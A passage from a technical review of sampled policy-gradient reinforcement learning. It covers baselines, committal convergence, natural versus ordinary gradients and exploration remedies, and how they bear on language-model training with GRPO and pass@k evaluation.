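Without a baseline, a draw of B in the example raises B's logit by $0.5/\pi(B)$, and a draw of C changes nothing because C earns zero. After three draws of B, its probability has risen from 0.35 to 0.69, 0.82 and then 0.89, and the odds of A against B have fallen from 1:7 to 1:29, 1:60 and then 1:110. Multiplying the chances that B comes up before A each time gives an 81% probability that the policy never takes A and converges to B. In the other 19% or so of runs, the policy takes A, whose logit then jumps by at least 20, making A almost certain. The exact rule reaches A every time. Reducing the step size to 0.1 lowers the chance that the policy never takes A to about 20%.

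Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, proved that this can happen with two actions that always earn 1 and 0. Let $p$ be the probability of the better action and $\theta$ its log-odds. The estimated natural gradient for $\theta$ is

$$\frac{1-b}{p}\ \text{ after the better action},\qquad \frac{b}{1-p}\ \text{ after the worse one}.$$

Its average is 1 for any baseline. If $b$ is negative, however, each draw of the worse action lowers $\theta$ and makes that action more likely to be drawn again. A baseline of −1 has the same effect as raising the rewards to 2 and 1 and using no baseline.

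The proof uses a run in which the policy takes the worse action every time. Each draw lowers $\theta$ by at least the step size times $|b|$, so the chance of taking the better action shrinks at least geometrically. These chances have a finite sum, so the probability of never taking the better action is greater than zero. With a baseline of −1, a step size of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the worse action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.881, 0.958 and 0.985 over the first three draws, and the chance of taking it forever is about 41%.

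Chung and colleagues also ran this task 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. The policy converged to the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs as the step size increased. They call this behaviour committal because the policy settles on whichever action it happened to take first.

Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the failure in this task, because both possible updates then raise $\theta$. The baseline that minimises variance, $b=1-p$, makes the two updates identical, so every sampled action gives the exact step.

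### Lower variance is not enough

With three actions, minimising the variance no longer guarantees success. Chung and colleagues prove this for rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a uniform starting policy. The minimum-variance baseline starts at about 0.57, so drawing the second-best action raises its logit. The baseline gives more weight to actions with larger gradients, so the second-best action's reward counts for less as that action becomes more common and its gradient shrinks. The baseline then falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards. The second-best action's reward therefore stays at least 0.13 above the baseline, and each draw raises its logit by at least a fixed amount. As in the two-action proof, the policy may never take the best action.

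A baseline between the two highest rewards, 0.7 and 1, guarantees convergence to the best action. Drawing the best action then raises its logit, and drawing any other action lowers that action's logit, so the best action's probability rises at every step. At the uniform policy, a baseline of 0.85 gives nearly twice the variance of the minimum-variance baseline, which shows that variance does not determine success. This is not a general method, because the trainer must know where the two highest rewards lie to choose such a baseline.

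Their experiments separate the two effects by raising or lowering the minimum-variance baseline by the same amount, which gives equal variance in both cases. In 15 runs with starting probabilities of about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.88 for the best, second-best and worst actions, every run with the baseline raised by 0.5 reached the best action. Some runs with the baseline lowered by 0.5, and some with the unchanged minimum-variance baseline, ended at the second-best action. With the value as the baseline, all the runs moved slowly toward the best action.

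The pattern also appears in a task with many states. Chung and colleagues placed an agent in a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the adjacent rooms and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. They calculated the action-values exactly, so the only noise came from which states and actions the policy visited. With the baseline lowered by 1, the policy became nearly deterministic before it learned to reach any goal, and its returns stayed at zero. With higher baselines, the policy stayed more varied and generally earned higher returns, but it did not fully converge to the best route.

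### The committal rate

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) made committal behaviour measurable. Suppose action $a$ is sampled at every step, whatever the policy's probabilities are. The algorithm's committal rate on $a$ is the largest power $\alpha$ for which $1-\pi_t(a)$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^\alpha$.

The chance of drawing $a$ forever is the product of $\pi_t(a)$ over all steps. This product is positive exactly when the probabilities of drawing something else, $1-\pi_t(a)$, have a finite sum. Their sum is infinite if they shrink like $1/t$, but finite if they shrink like $1/t^{1.1}$. An algorithm that is certain to reach the best action must therefore have a committal rate of at most 1 on every other action it could draw at the start.

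The natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate when rewards are positive. Each draw of action $a$ raises its logit by at least a fixed amount, so the total probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially. The sampled ordinary gradient multiplies the logit change by $1-\pi(a)$ instead of dividing it by $\pi(a)$, so its steps get shorter as $\pi(a)$ approaches 1. Its committal rate is exactly 1.

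Mei and colleagues compare three rules. The third, the geometry-aware normalised policy gradient, rescales every ordinary gradient step to the same length.

| Rule | Exact gradients | One sampled action per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Shortfall shrinks as $1/t$ | Converges to the best action |
| Natural gradient | Shortfall shrinks geometrically | Can converge to any action |
| Normalised gradient | Shortfall shrinks geometrically | Can converge to any action |

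The order of preference among the methods reverses when the trainer has to rely on sampled actions. The normalised gradient fails even though its steps all have the same length and their variance is therefore bounded, which is further evidence that large variance is not the root of the problem.

A committal rate of at most 1 is necessary but not sufficient. An algorithm that never changes the policy has a rate of zero, and so does the natural gradient with a baseline above the highest reward. With such a baseline, taking any action lowers its probability, so the policy never settles.

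These results imply a trade-off between speed and certainty. Mei and colleagues consider algorithms for which drawing the best action every time raises its probability at least as fast as any other sequence of draws. They also assume that the committal rate is the same for the best action and at least one other. If such an algorithm is certain to reach the best action, it has no chance of converging to a single action faster than $1/t$. The baseline between the two highest rewards avoids the trade-off because its committal rate is infinite for the best action and zero for the others, but setting it requires information that the trainer does not normally have.

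The proof that the natural gradient can fail assumes that rewards are positive and free of noise, that there is no baseline, and that the number of samples per step is constant. Taking more samples per step makes failure less likely but does not rule it out as long as that number stays fixed.

The result depends on the assumption of positive rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward has no effect on the exact natural gradient, but it does change the sampled updates. In the three-action example, the rewards become 0, −0.5 and −1, so drawing A has no effect and drawing B or C makes that action less likely. The policy can no longer get stuck on B, so the 81% failure rate disappears. The result therefore applies to a particular estimator and does not show that every sampled version of the natural gradient fails.

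Mei and colleagues suggest that the trade-off explains why TRPO and PPO often need several random seeds to succeed, since both derive from the natural gradient. The link is plausible but indirect, because both methods normally use baselines and limit how far each update can move the policy, and the theorems model neither.

### Using the value as the baseline

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, showed that the true value is a safe baseline when rewards are noise-free. As one action $a$ becomes dominant, the value approaches $r(a)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference between them, which sets the size of the update, is at most $1-\pi(a)$. Repeated draws of $a$ therefore raise its logit only about as fast as $\log t$, so the baseline lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1.

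Suppose the probabilities of A, B and C in the example have reached 0.001, 0.99 and 0.009, so that the value is 0.496. Another draw of B raises its logit by 0.505 without a baseline, but by only 0.004 with the value as the baseline. The policy will eventually take A, and with this baseline A's logit will then rise by 504.

The variance is unbounded with or without this baseline, but the jump is harmless here because A is better than average. With noise-free rewards and the true value as the baseline, an update always raises the probability of the sampled action if it is better than average and lowers it if it is worse, so the average reward never falls, whatever the step size. In simulations with uniform starting policies, the shortfall shrank roughly as $1/t$. The baseline removes the failure, but the method loses the geometric convergence of the exact rule, as expected from the trade-off.

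Noisy rewards make the large jumps dangerous. Suppose the policy has the same probabilities as before, but the reward for C is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its average is still zero. If the policy samples C and receives +1, the logit of C rises by $(1-0.496)/0.009$, or 56. The other two actions then have a combined probability of about $5\times10^{-23}$, so in practice the policy will never sample them again.

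To handle noise, Mei, Chung and colleagues choose a different step size for each draw. For rewards between −1 and 1 it is $\pi(a)\,|A(a)|/8$, where $a$ is the sampled action. The factor $\pi(a)$ cancels the division in the estimate, leaving an average logit change of

$$\frac{\pi(a)\,A(a)\,|A(a)|}{8}.$$

With this step size, the policy provably converges to the best action with probability 1. But the average update is again proportional to the action's probability, as it is for the ordinary gradient. In the original example, a noise-free draw of A would raise its logit by 0.075 instead of 15.5. The step size therefore makes the natural gradient safe under noise by removing its main benefit in the exact setting, which is that updates do not shrink for unlikely actions. The proof also requires the true value of the policy and the true advantage of the sampled action, and the trainer knows neither.

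Their simulation shows how long convergence can take. It had 20 actions, and the best two had average rewards of about 0.97 and 0.95. Individual rewards for the best action were about 3 above or below its average. The policy initially chose the second-best action with probability 0.88, and it took about eight million steps to reach the best one.

### Costs and truncated estimates

A second line of work obtains guarantees by giving the policy costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. Li and Lan (2023), in *Policy Mirror Descent Inherently Explores Action Space*, analyse the exponentiated update with sampled costs between 0 and 1 and no added exploration. In a task with one state, the method is the same as EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs an opponent may control.

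The proof depends on using costs rather than rewards. A sampled cost $c(a)$ multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-x}$, with $x=\eta\,c(a)/\pi(a)$. When $x$ is positive, $e^{-x}$ is at most $1-x+x^2/2$, so the error of a linear approximation is at most $x^2/2$. A rare action has a large $x$, but the policy seldom takes it, and the update can remove only the little probability it has. Each of these effects contributes a factor of $\pi(a)$, which together cancel the $\pi(a)^2$ in the denominator of $x^2$, so each action adds at most $\eta^2/2$ to the average error per step. The bound fails for rewards because they make $x$ negative. In the draw of A that raised its logit by 15.5, the exponential factor is about 5.4 million, while the quadratic approximation gives 137.

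For $K$ actions and $k$ draws in a one-state task, with a suitably small step size, the expected shortfall of a policy picked at random from the run is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2K\log K}{k}}.$$

For three actions and a shortfall of 0.1, this requires about 660 draws. The theorem is compatible with the failures above because it uses costs instead of rewards and bounds only the average shortfall over many possible runs. Li and Lan do not expect this estimator to give a high-probability guarantee for a single run, because its variance is unbounded for rare actions.

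They obtain such a guarantee with a second estimator, which adds up the costs that follow an action's first appearance in the data and does not divide by the action's probability. This keeps its values bounded, but they are unreliable for rare actions. An action that never appears would get a cost of zero, the best possible, so the estimator ignores the data for any action whose probability is below a threshold and assigns it the highest possible cost. They prove that, even with this deliberate bias against rare actions, the probability of every optimal action stays above a minimum with high probability.

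When the penalty uses the KL divergence, the number of samples this guarantee requires grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of time steps that matter. The number grows only polynomially if the penalty uses a distance based on Tsallis entropy, an alternative to the usual entropy. But this also replaces the exponentiated update with a different rule, so the polynomial guarantee does not apply to the natural policy gradient.

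Both results assume that every policy during training visits every state often enough. Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, point out that the constants in the guarantees therefore depend on how the algorithm behaves and can be arbitrarily large. Their method assumes instead that some optimal policy explores the states sufficiently. It reaches a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ with high probability using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and it uses the data to determine when it has explored enough. It applies to tabular policies and to linear approximations, and the tabular version again uses a Tsallis distance. There is still no comparable guarantee for the KL version without forced exploration.

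### Sampling from a more exploratory policy

Another remedy is to choose the training actions with a separate policy $\mu$ that gives every action a reasonable chance. Dividing by $\mu(a)$ instead of $\pi(a)$ then keeps the estimate correct on average. If $\mu$ is an equal mixture of the current policy and the uniform policy, it picks A in the example with probability 0.19. Each draw of A then raises A's logit by 4.0 instead of 15.5, and A is drawn almost four times as often.

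Chung and colleagues prove that this works for noisy, bounded rewards and any bounded baseline. The policy converges to the best action if $t\,\epsilon_t^2$ grows without limit, where $\epsilon_t$ is the lowest probability that $\mu$ gives any action at step $t$. Exploration can therefore fade over time, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt t$. This is the most complete remedy for small tasks, because it needs neither the true value nor noise-free rewards.

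The main drawback of forced exploration is that the trainer must keep taking actions that already look bad. Li and Lan object to this where bad actions are risky. A poor exploration schedule also wastes data. Ju and Lan cite an analysis in which simple uniform exploration needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples, against $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a carefully timed schedule. Uniform exploration also becomes weaker as the number of actions grows. With 100,000 actions, an equal mixture of the policy and the uniform distribution guarantees each action a probability of only 0.000005, so with a step size of 1 a single draw can change a logit by up to 200,000 times the advantage.

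### Several independent runs

A trainer can also do several natural-gradient runs and keep the best one. Mei and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed to reduce the failure probability to $\delta$ grows only as $\log(1/\delta)$, and that the best run converges geometrically. In the three-action example without a baseline, where 81% of runs fail, 23 runs give a 99% chance that at least one reaches A.

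The logarithm is multiplied by a constant that depends on the starting policy. If A's starting probability is 0.005 instead of 0.05, with the difference added to C, a run fails about 98% of the time and the trainer needs about 215 runs. The method works well when one run has a fair chance of success, but most runs are wasted when the starting policy rarely samples the best action.

### Certain convergence can still be slow

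The strongest later result concerns the ordinary policy gradient. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* analysed this method with exact gradients. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the sampled version also converges to the best action with probability 1 in one-state tasks with noisy, bounded rewards. The proof holds for any constant step size, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. Earlier proofs required step sizes below about 0.00007 in the task that the paper simulates.

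The proof depends on the factor $1-\pi(a)$, which prevents the policy from taking one action forever at any step size. The natural gradient without a baseline lacks this factor, so the ordinary gradient is safer when the trainer has only samples and no good baseline.

A guarantee of convergence with probability 1 doesn't limit how long convergence takes. The simulation had four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ran ten times at each step size. All the runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. At a step size of 100, one run was still far from the best reward after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. The policies in these runs had put almost all their probability on a worse action, so they rarely sampled the others.

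A rare best action causes the same delay under the natural gradient, even with a perfect baseline. The sampled rule matches the exact one only on average, with a long wait for the best action followed by one very large update when it is drawn. If that action has a one-in-a-million probability, a run of 1,000 draws has a 0.1% chance of including it. In the other 99.9% of runs, nothing the trainer observes distinguishes it from the other actions that were never drawn. A baseline does not help with this because it only changes how the policy responds to the actions it takes.

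## Which actions language-model training observes

Knowing every advantage is the condition for the exact exponentiated update that language-model training is furthest from meeting. The figures in the table are for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, responses of 1,000 tokens and 16 responses per prompt.

| Condition | Whole response as the action | Single token as the action |
|---|---|---|
| Every advantage known | Rewards for 16 of $10^{5000}$ responses | One token tried out of 100,000 after most prefixes |
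| Separate logits | No, responses share weights | No, prefixes share weights |
| Normaliser over every action | Too large to compute | The softmax function computes it |

### Counting the observed tokens

The 16 responses contain 16,000 tokens in total. The model chose each one after assigning probabilities to 100,000 possible tokens, so it had 1.6 billion options in all, and the trainer observes what followed only the 16,000 it chose.

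All 16 responses start from the same prompt, so they provide 16 draws of the first token. They soon diverge after that. If two responses that have matched so far have a 90% chance of sharing the next token, the chance that they still match is 0.5% after 50 tokens and 0.003% after 100. Even among the 120 pairs that 16 responses form, a 100-token match is unlikely, so almost every prefix longer than that occurs only once.

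Repeated draws from the same prefix also overlap. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) gives the expected number of different tokens in $K$ draws as

$$\sum_v \big(1-(1-\pi(v))^K\big).$$

In the three-action example, 16 draws include 2.56 distinct actions on average. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the average is only 1.15.

The trainer usually has no separate score for each token either. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* that GRPO typically gives every token in a response the same advantage, calculated from the reward for the whole response. A wrong step therefore gets the same credit as the correct steps if the solution still reaches the right answer.

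In the half-written solution from earlier, a particular next token raises the chance of success from 30% to 45%. If the trainer uses 0.3 as the baseline, a response that continues with that token gives an estimate of +0.7 with probability 0.45 and −0.3 with probability 0.55. These estimates average to the correct value of +0.15, but a single response is more likely than not to push the token's probability in the wrong direction. These errors can average out only if the same weights affect many similar prefixes.

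### The update from one sampled token

Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$ at one position, $k$ the sampled token and $\hat A$ its estimated advantage. The ordinary gradient of $\hat A\log\pi(k)$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\hat A\,\big(\mathbf 1[v=k]-\pi(v)\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1[v=k]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the same expression for GRPO, with one more factor for any difference between the current policy and the policy that wrote the response. Nothing in the formula depends on how good the other tokens are.

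The table applies this update to the three-action example, with a step size of 1 and the true advantage of the sampled action.

| Update | New A | New B | New C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 0.225 |
| Ordinary, after drawing A | 0.140 | 0.357 | 0.504 | 0.318 |
| Ordinary, after drawing B | 0.051 | 0.429 | 0.521 | 0.265 |
| Ordinary, after drawing C | 0.052 | 0.387 | 0.561 | 0.245 |
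| Exact ordinary step | 0.054 | 0.401 | 0.545 | 0.254 |
| Exact natural step | 0.104 | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.323 |

The sampled update equals the exact ordinary gradient step on average, so taking more samples brings it closer to that step and not to the natural gradient step.

Drawing C, the worst action, raises the probability of B by 11% and that of A by 3%, although A is better than B. B gains more because it was already more probable. If A and B swapped rewards and the baseline stayed the same, drawing C would have the same effect.

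Wang and colleagues also consider a change to the sampled token's logit alone, which takes the same proportion of probability from every other token. The full update changes all the logits, so the proportions differ. For a short step, the relative change in the probability of an unsampled token is

$$\eta\,\hat A\Big(\sum_u\pi(u)^2-\pi(v)-\pi(k)\Big).$$

Rewarding a sampled token can also raise the probability of a token that was not sampled. In the table, drawing A slightly raises the probability of B, because the update lowers C's logit the most and some of the probability that C loses goes to B.

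The result is simpler when a group of $G$ draws comes from the same state, as with the first token or with whole responses. Subtracting the group's average reward makes the estimated advantages sum to zero, so the $-\pi(v)$ terms cancel and the logits of unsampled actions do not move. Their probabilities still change through the normaliser, all by the same proportion, which for a short step is

$$-\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\hat A_j\,\pi(a_j).$$

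Suppose four draws give B once, C three times and A not at all. The estimated advantages are +0.375 for B and −0.125 for each C, and a step of size 1 raises the probability of A by 2%. If B had a probability of 0.60 and C of 0.35, the same four draws would lower A by 2.7%. An unsampled action gains probability when the penalised actions are more probable under the policy than the rewarded ones, and loses it in the opposite case. As training makes rewarded responses more probable, good responses it has not sampled tend to lose probability.

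### Do the failures on small problems carry over?

The proofs that a sampled natural gradient can get stuck on a bad action depend on dividing by the action's probability, which the token update above does not do. When A is sampled, the token update raises A's logit by 0.74, compared with 15.5 under the sampled natural gradient, and it cannot move any logit by more than $\eta|\hat A|$. The sampled ordinary gradient also eventually reaches the best action in one-state tasks with distinct average rewards, so the theorems about permanent failure do not apply directly.

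The delays do transfer to language-model training. A run of a few thousand steps can end long before a rare response appears, so a long enough delay has the same effect on that run as a permanent failure.

Group baselines add a limitation that the small-problem proofs do not model. If every response to a prompt fails, every reward equals the group average, so all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The same happens when every response succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these "zero-advantage groups". When a policy always gives the same wrong answer to a prompt, the rewards for that prompt therefore neither reinforce nor discourage the answer.

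### Good responses that never appear

A response with a probability of 0.001 is missing from 98.4% of groups of 16 sampled responses, since $0.999^{16}=0.984$. A 95% chance of sampling it at least once requires about 3,000 samples.

| Probability of a good response | Missing from 16 samples | Missing from 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | Almost never |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 59.9% |
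| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 95.0% |

Training can return to the same prompt, which gives it more chances to sample a given response. If the response's probability stayed at 0.001, a hundred visits with 16 samples each would produce it at least once about 80% of the time. But the updates between visits can lower that probability.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular set of rare correct responses. Let $\mu$ be the probability of any correct response and $\tau$ the probability of the rare set. For $N$ samples the chance is

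$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that a group contains no response from the rare set. The other two remove the groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong, because those groups cause no update. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\tau=0.01$, the chance of an update from a group with no rare responses is 49% for 2 samples, 92% for 8, 72% for 32 and 0.6% for 512. The risk is greatest for medium-sized groups because they nearly always change the policy but usually contain no rare responses.

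Plyusov and colleagues also prove that correct responses outside the sample can lose probability while the total probability of correct responses grows. They simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose for every group size, but with medium-sized groups it became concentrated on a small part of those actions. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, training a language model with groups of 8 gave better single answers than training with groups of 2, but a lower pass@256, which is the share of problems for which at least one of 256 sampled answers is correct.

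One remedy multiplies a group's advantages by $(1-\hat\mu)^\gamma$, where $\hat\mu$ is the share of correct responses in the group and $\gamma$ is a constant. This weakens the updates from easy prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model and groups of 8, it raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3. The weighting adds no new responses to the groups, but the responses they miss lose less probability.

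In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) increase the number of samples, $N$. They split the one-step change in the probability of correct tokens into a part from sampled tokens, which is never negative, and a part from unsampled tokens, which can be negative. The second part depends on sums of squared probabilities. A token of probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ to these sums on average, so the second part shrinks as $N$ grows. They also continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 samples per prompt. Its mathematics scores rose again with 512 samples per prompt but fell with further training at 16.

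The theory in both papers uses a simplified update that multiplies a sampled action's logit change by an extra factor, the action's own probability. The update that Wang and colleagues derive does not have this factor, so the simplified version understates how much a single success raises a rare response, and the group sizes at which its simulations improve are not predictions for real models. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) points out that larger groups also have limits, since $p^2(1-p)^N$ falls slowly when $p$ is small and covering all the rare correct responses would take a prohibitive number of samples.

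### How shared parameters change unseen responses

In a tabular policy, an unsampled response can gain or lose only through the softmax function. Shared weights also change its logits directly. For a short step, the logit of token $v$ after a different prefix $s'$ changes by

$$\eta\,\hat A\;\nabla z_v(s')^\top\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s).$$

The sign depends on whether the same weight changes would raise both quantities.

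In the example with one shared parameter, training on one action can nearly double or halve the probability of another. The score of each action is a fixed number plus $\theta x$, with $x=2$ for B and $x=0$ for C. Suppose the policy draws B, and the trainer takes an ordinary gradient step of size 1 with B's true advantage of 0.275. If A has $x=3$, its probability rises from 0.050 to 0.093, although the policy has not tried it. If A has $x=-1$, its probability falls to 0.025. The rewards are the same in both cases, and only the similarity between A and B differs.

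Sharing helps when similar responses have similar rewards. Huang and colleagues assume that the reward is an exact linear function of $d$ fixed features of the prompt and response, and that the policy's scores are linear in the same features. A trainer can then use the features of responses it has seen to learn about those it hasn't. They prove guarantees for some regularised training methods in which the number of samples grows with $d$ and with the difficulty of finding good responses under the starting model, but does not depend explicitly on the number of possible responses. In a real network, the features change during training and may not predict the reward, so these guarantees don't establish how much sharing usually helps.

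Hao and colleagues estimated changes in the entropy of token probabilities by assuming that logits are independent. In three models, the estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.39 to 0.42. This is indirect evidence that the tabular calculation captures part of the change in token probabilities after a given prefix but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

### What the starting model contributes

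When training starts from a pretrained model, the logarithm of the number of responses in the bound on the exact natural rule's shortfall becomes $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the starting probability of an optimal response.

The proof takes a few lines. After $t$ exact steps on one prompt, the policy $\pi_t$ is proportional to $\pi_0e^{\eta t r}$, so it maximises the expected reward minus $1/(\eta t)$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Compare it with the policy $\pi^*$ that samples from $\pi_0$ but keeps only optimal responses. This policy earns the maximum reward $J^*$. It multiplies the probability of each optimal response by $1/p$, so its divergence from $\pi_0$ is $\log(1/p)$. Since $\pi_t$ does at least as well on the penalised objective,

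$$J(\pi_t)\;\ge\;J^*-\frac{\log(1/p)}{\eta t}.$$

Huang and colleagues define the coverage $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ as the average of $1/p$ over prompts, which is the expected number of samples needed to find an optimal response. Their bound on the shortfall is $\log\mathcal C_{\text{base}}/(\eta t)$. A few hard prompts can dominate this average. If 99 prompts in 100 have $p=0.5$ and the last has $p=10^{-6}$, the coverage is about 10,000 and its logarithm is 9.2. The bound also holds if $\log\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ is replaced by the average of $\log(1/p)$, which is 0.82 in this example.

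The logarithmic bound assumes that the trainer already knows every reward. If the trainer has to find the good response by sampling, this takes about $1/p$ attempts on average. Lowering $p$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the bound on the number of exact steps but multiplies the expected number of samples by 1,000.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a result of this kind for models with fixed features and one correct response per prompt. If the starting model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$, a variant of the policy gradient reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ with on the order of

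$$\frac{1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

reward queries, apart from logarithms. Here $\gamma$ is the margin by which some setting of the weights can score each correct token above the alternatives. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. For prompts on which the starting model does little better than guessing, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

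Rewards for individual steps remove this exponential growth. Finding a three-digit code by trying whole codes can take 1,000 attempts, but it takes at most 30 if the lock confirms each digit. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that if a trainer can check the response after each token, the number of queries grows only linearly with the response's length and, in the worst case, with the size of the vocabulary. In their simulations, when the probability of success on a prompt started near zero, training with a reward for the final answer left it there, while step-by-step rewards raised it.

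The ordinary gradient can learn slowly even from a good starting model. Huang and colleagues construct a one-prompt task in which the starting model needs at most six samples, on average, to produce an optimal response. Although the policy is tabular and the trainer knows the exact gradient, the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small while the average reward rises. The ordinary gradient then needs exponentially many steps to recover. The exponent is of order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall, so dividing $\varepsilon$ by four roughly doubles the exponent. This is a more extreme version of the detour through B in the three-action example.

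A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model does not prevent this collapse. The penalty must be weak enough to let the policy come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the best response has fallen almost to zero.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and then solved more problems. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

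An example with two problems shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Its average success rate is 25.5%, and its expected pass@256 is 96%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0.01%, the average success rate rises to 45%, but the expected pass@256 falls to 51%.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to hard problems. The starting model answered 25 hard questions from the GSM8K benchmark correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. On a set of competition problems, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. For two of these problems, they also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the starting model. The solutions resembled those the starting model was already likely to write.

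These tests measure which problems a model can solve in a realistic number of samples, so they cannot show that an ability was entirely absent beforehand. A softmax policy gives every response a positive probability, and a problem that a model solves once in a million attempts has only a 0.03% chance of being solved in 256 attempts. The evaluation also excluded the least likely tokens at each position, so some responses with positive probability could not appear.

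The decline at large $k$ also shows where training departs from the exact theory. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, pass@$k$ for a problem depends only on the total probability of its correct responses. For a tabular policy, an exact natural gradient step raises that total on every training prompt not already solved with certainty, and so does a short enough ordinary gradient step. Neither step would change a tabular policy on new problems. The gains and losses on test benchmarks must therefore come from parameters shared across problems, although sampling determines which updates those parameters receive. Plyusov and colleagues found that pass@$k$ could also fall in mazes with only one correct path each, where training cannot move probability from one correct response to another.

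Changing the training method made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and four other algorithms by the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the starting model's pass@256. On held-out problems of the same kind as the training set, the gaps ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@$k$ slightly, but the starting model still scored higher at large $k$. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads out its probabilities, did not close this gap either.

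In a 2026 reply, Cai and colleagues report that a model can learn to solve problems it could not solve at the start if its training includes outside help. They had the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times, repeated this with three random seeds, and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then wrote solutions for ten problems that needed more than 32 attempts and ten that remained unsolved after 256. The model trained on these solutions, then did reinforcement learning on problems chosen to suit its current level. They repeated the cycle three times.

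Combining teacher solutions, problem selection and reinforcement learning raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed it by −0.5 points, so the reply's results agree with those of Yue and colleagues for the ordinary method. Because the gain came from the combination, it is not evidence that reward alone would have found the new solutions.

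In BroRL, Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from using too few samples, and their model did improve again with 512. But they compared it with a model that had already gone through long reinforcement training, so the gains do not show whether it solves problems that the model before any reinforcement training could not solve in many attempts.

These experiments suggest that, in models with up to 32 billion parameters, training with small groups and a reward for the final answer mostly makes existing solutions more likely, and can make others harder to find. They do not show whether the same is true of larger models, much longer training or rewards for individual steps.

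### Substitutes for the missing actions

A learned critic is a second network that estimates the value of a prefix, as in PPO. If its estimates are accurate, it gives the token in the half-written solution an advantage of 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 directly, instead of +0.7 or −0.3 from a single reward. This improves the estimate for the sampled token. To score the alternatives as well, the trainer would have to evaluate the prefix followed by each possible next token, which takes $10^8$ evaluations for a response of 1,000 tokens. Scoring only the 20 most likely tokens would take 20,000, but the critic's estimates would be unreliable for continuations that are rare in its training data. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, PPO with a critic did about as well as the five methods without one, so better credit for sampled tokens did not by itself remove the gap.

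In branching, a trainer tries several next tokens after the same prefix and samples several completions for each. This measures the tokens' advantages with real rewards, but the number of completions needed grows quickly. A trainer needs about 44 completions to estimate a success rate of 45% with a standard error of 0.075, which is half the advantage in the example. Testing twenty candidate tokens at one position would take about 880 completions.

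Trying different tokens takes the least extra computation at the first position, because every response shares it. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares responses that begin with different first tokens and finds that the success rate changes little, even for much less likely tokens. In one example, responses that began with the 19th and 20th most likely tokens reached the same correct answer as those that began with the top two. These tokens must therefore have small advantages, so an exact natural step would barely change their probabilities. Yet the probability of the top first token rose during training. Trying different first tokens adds variety to the solutions but does not reveal a much better first token.

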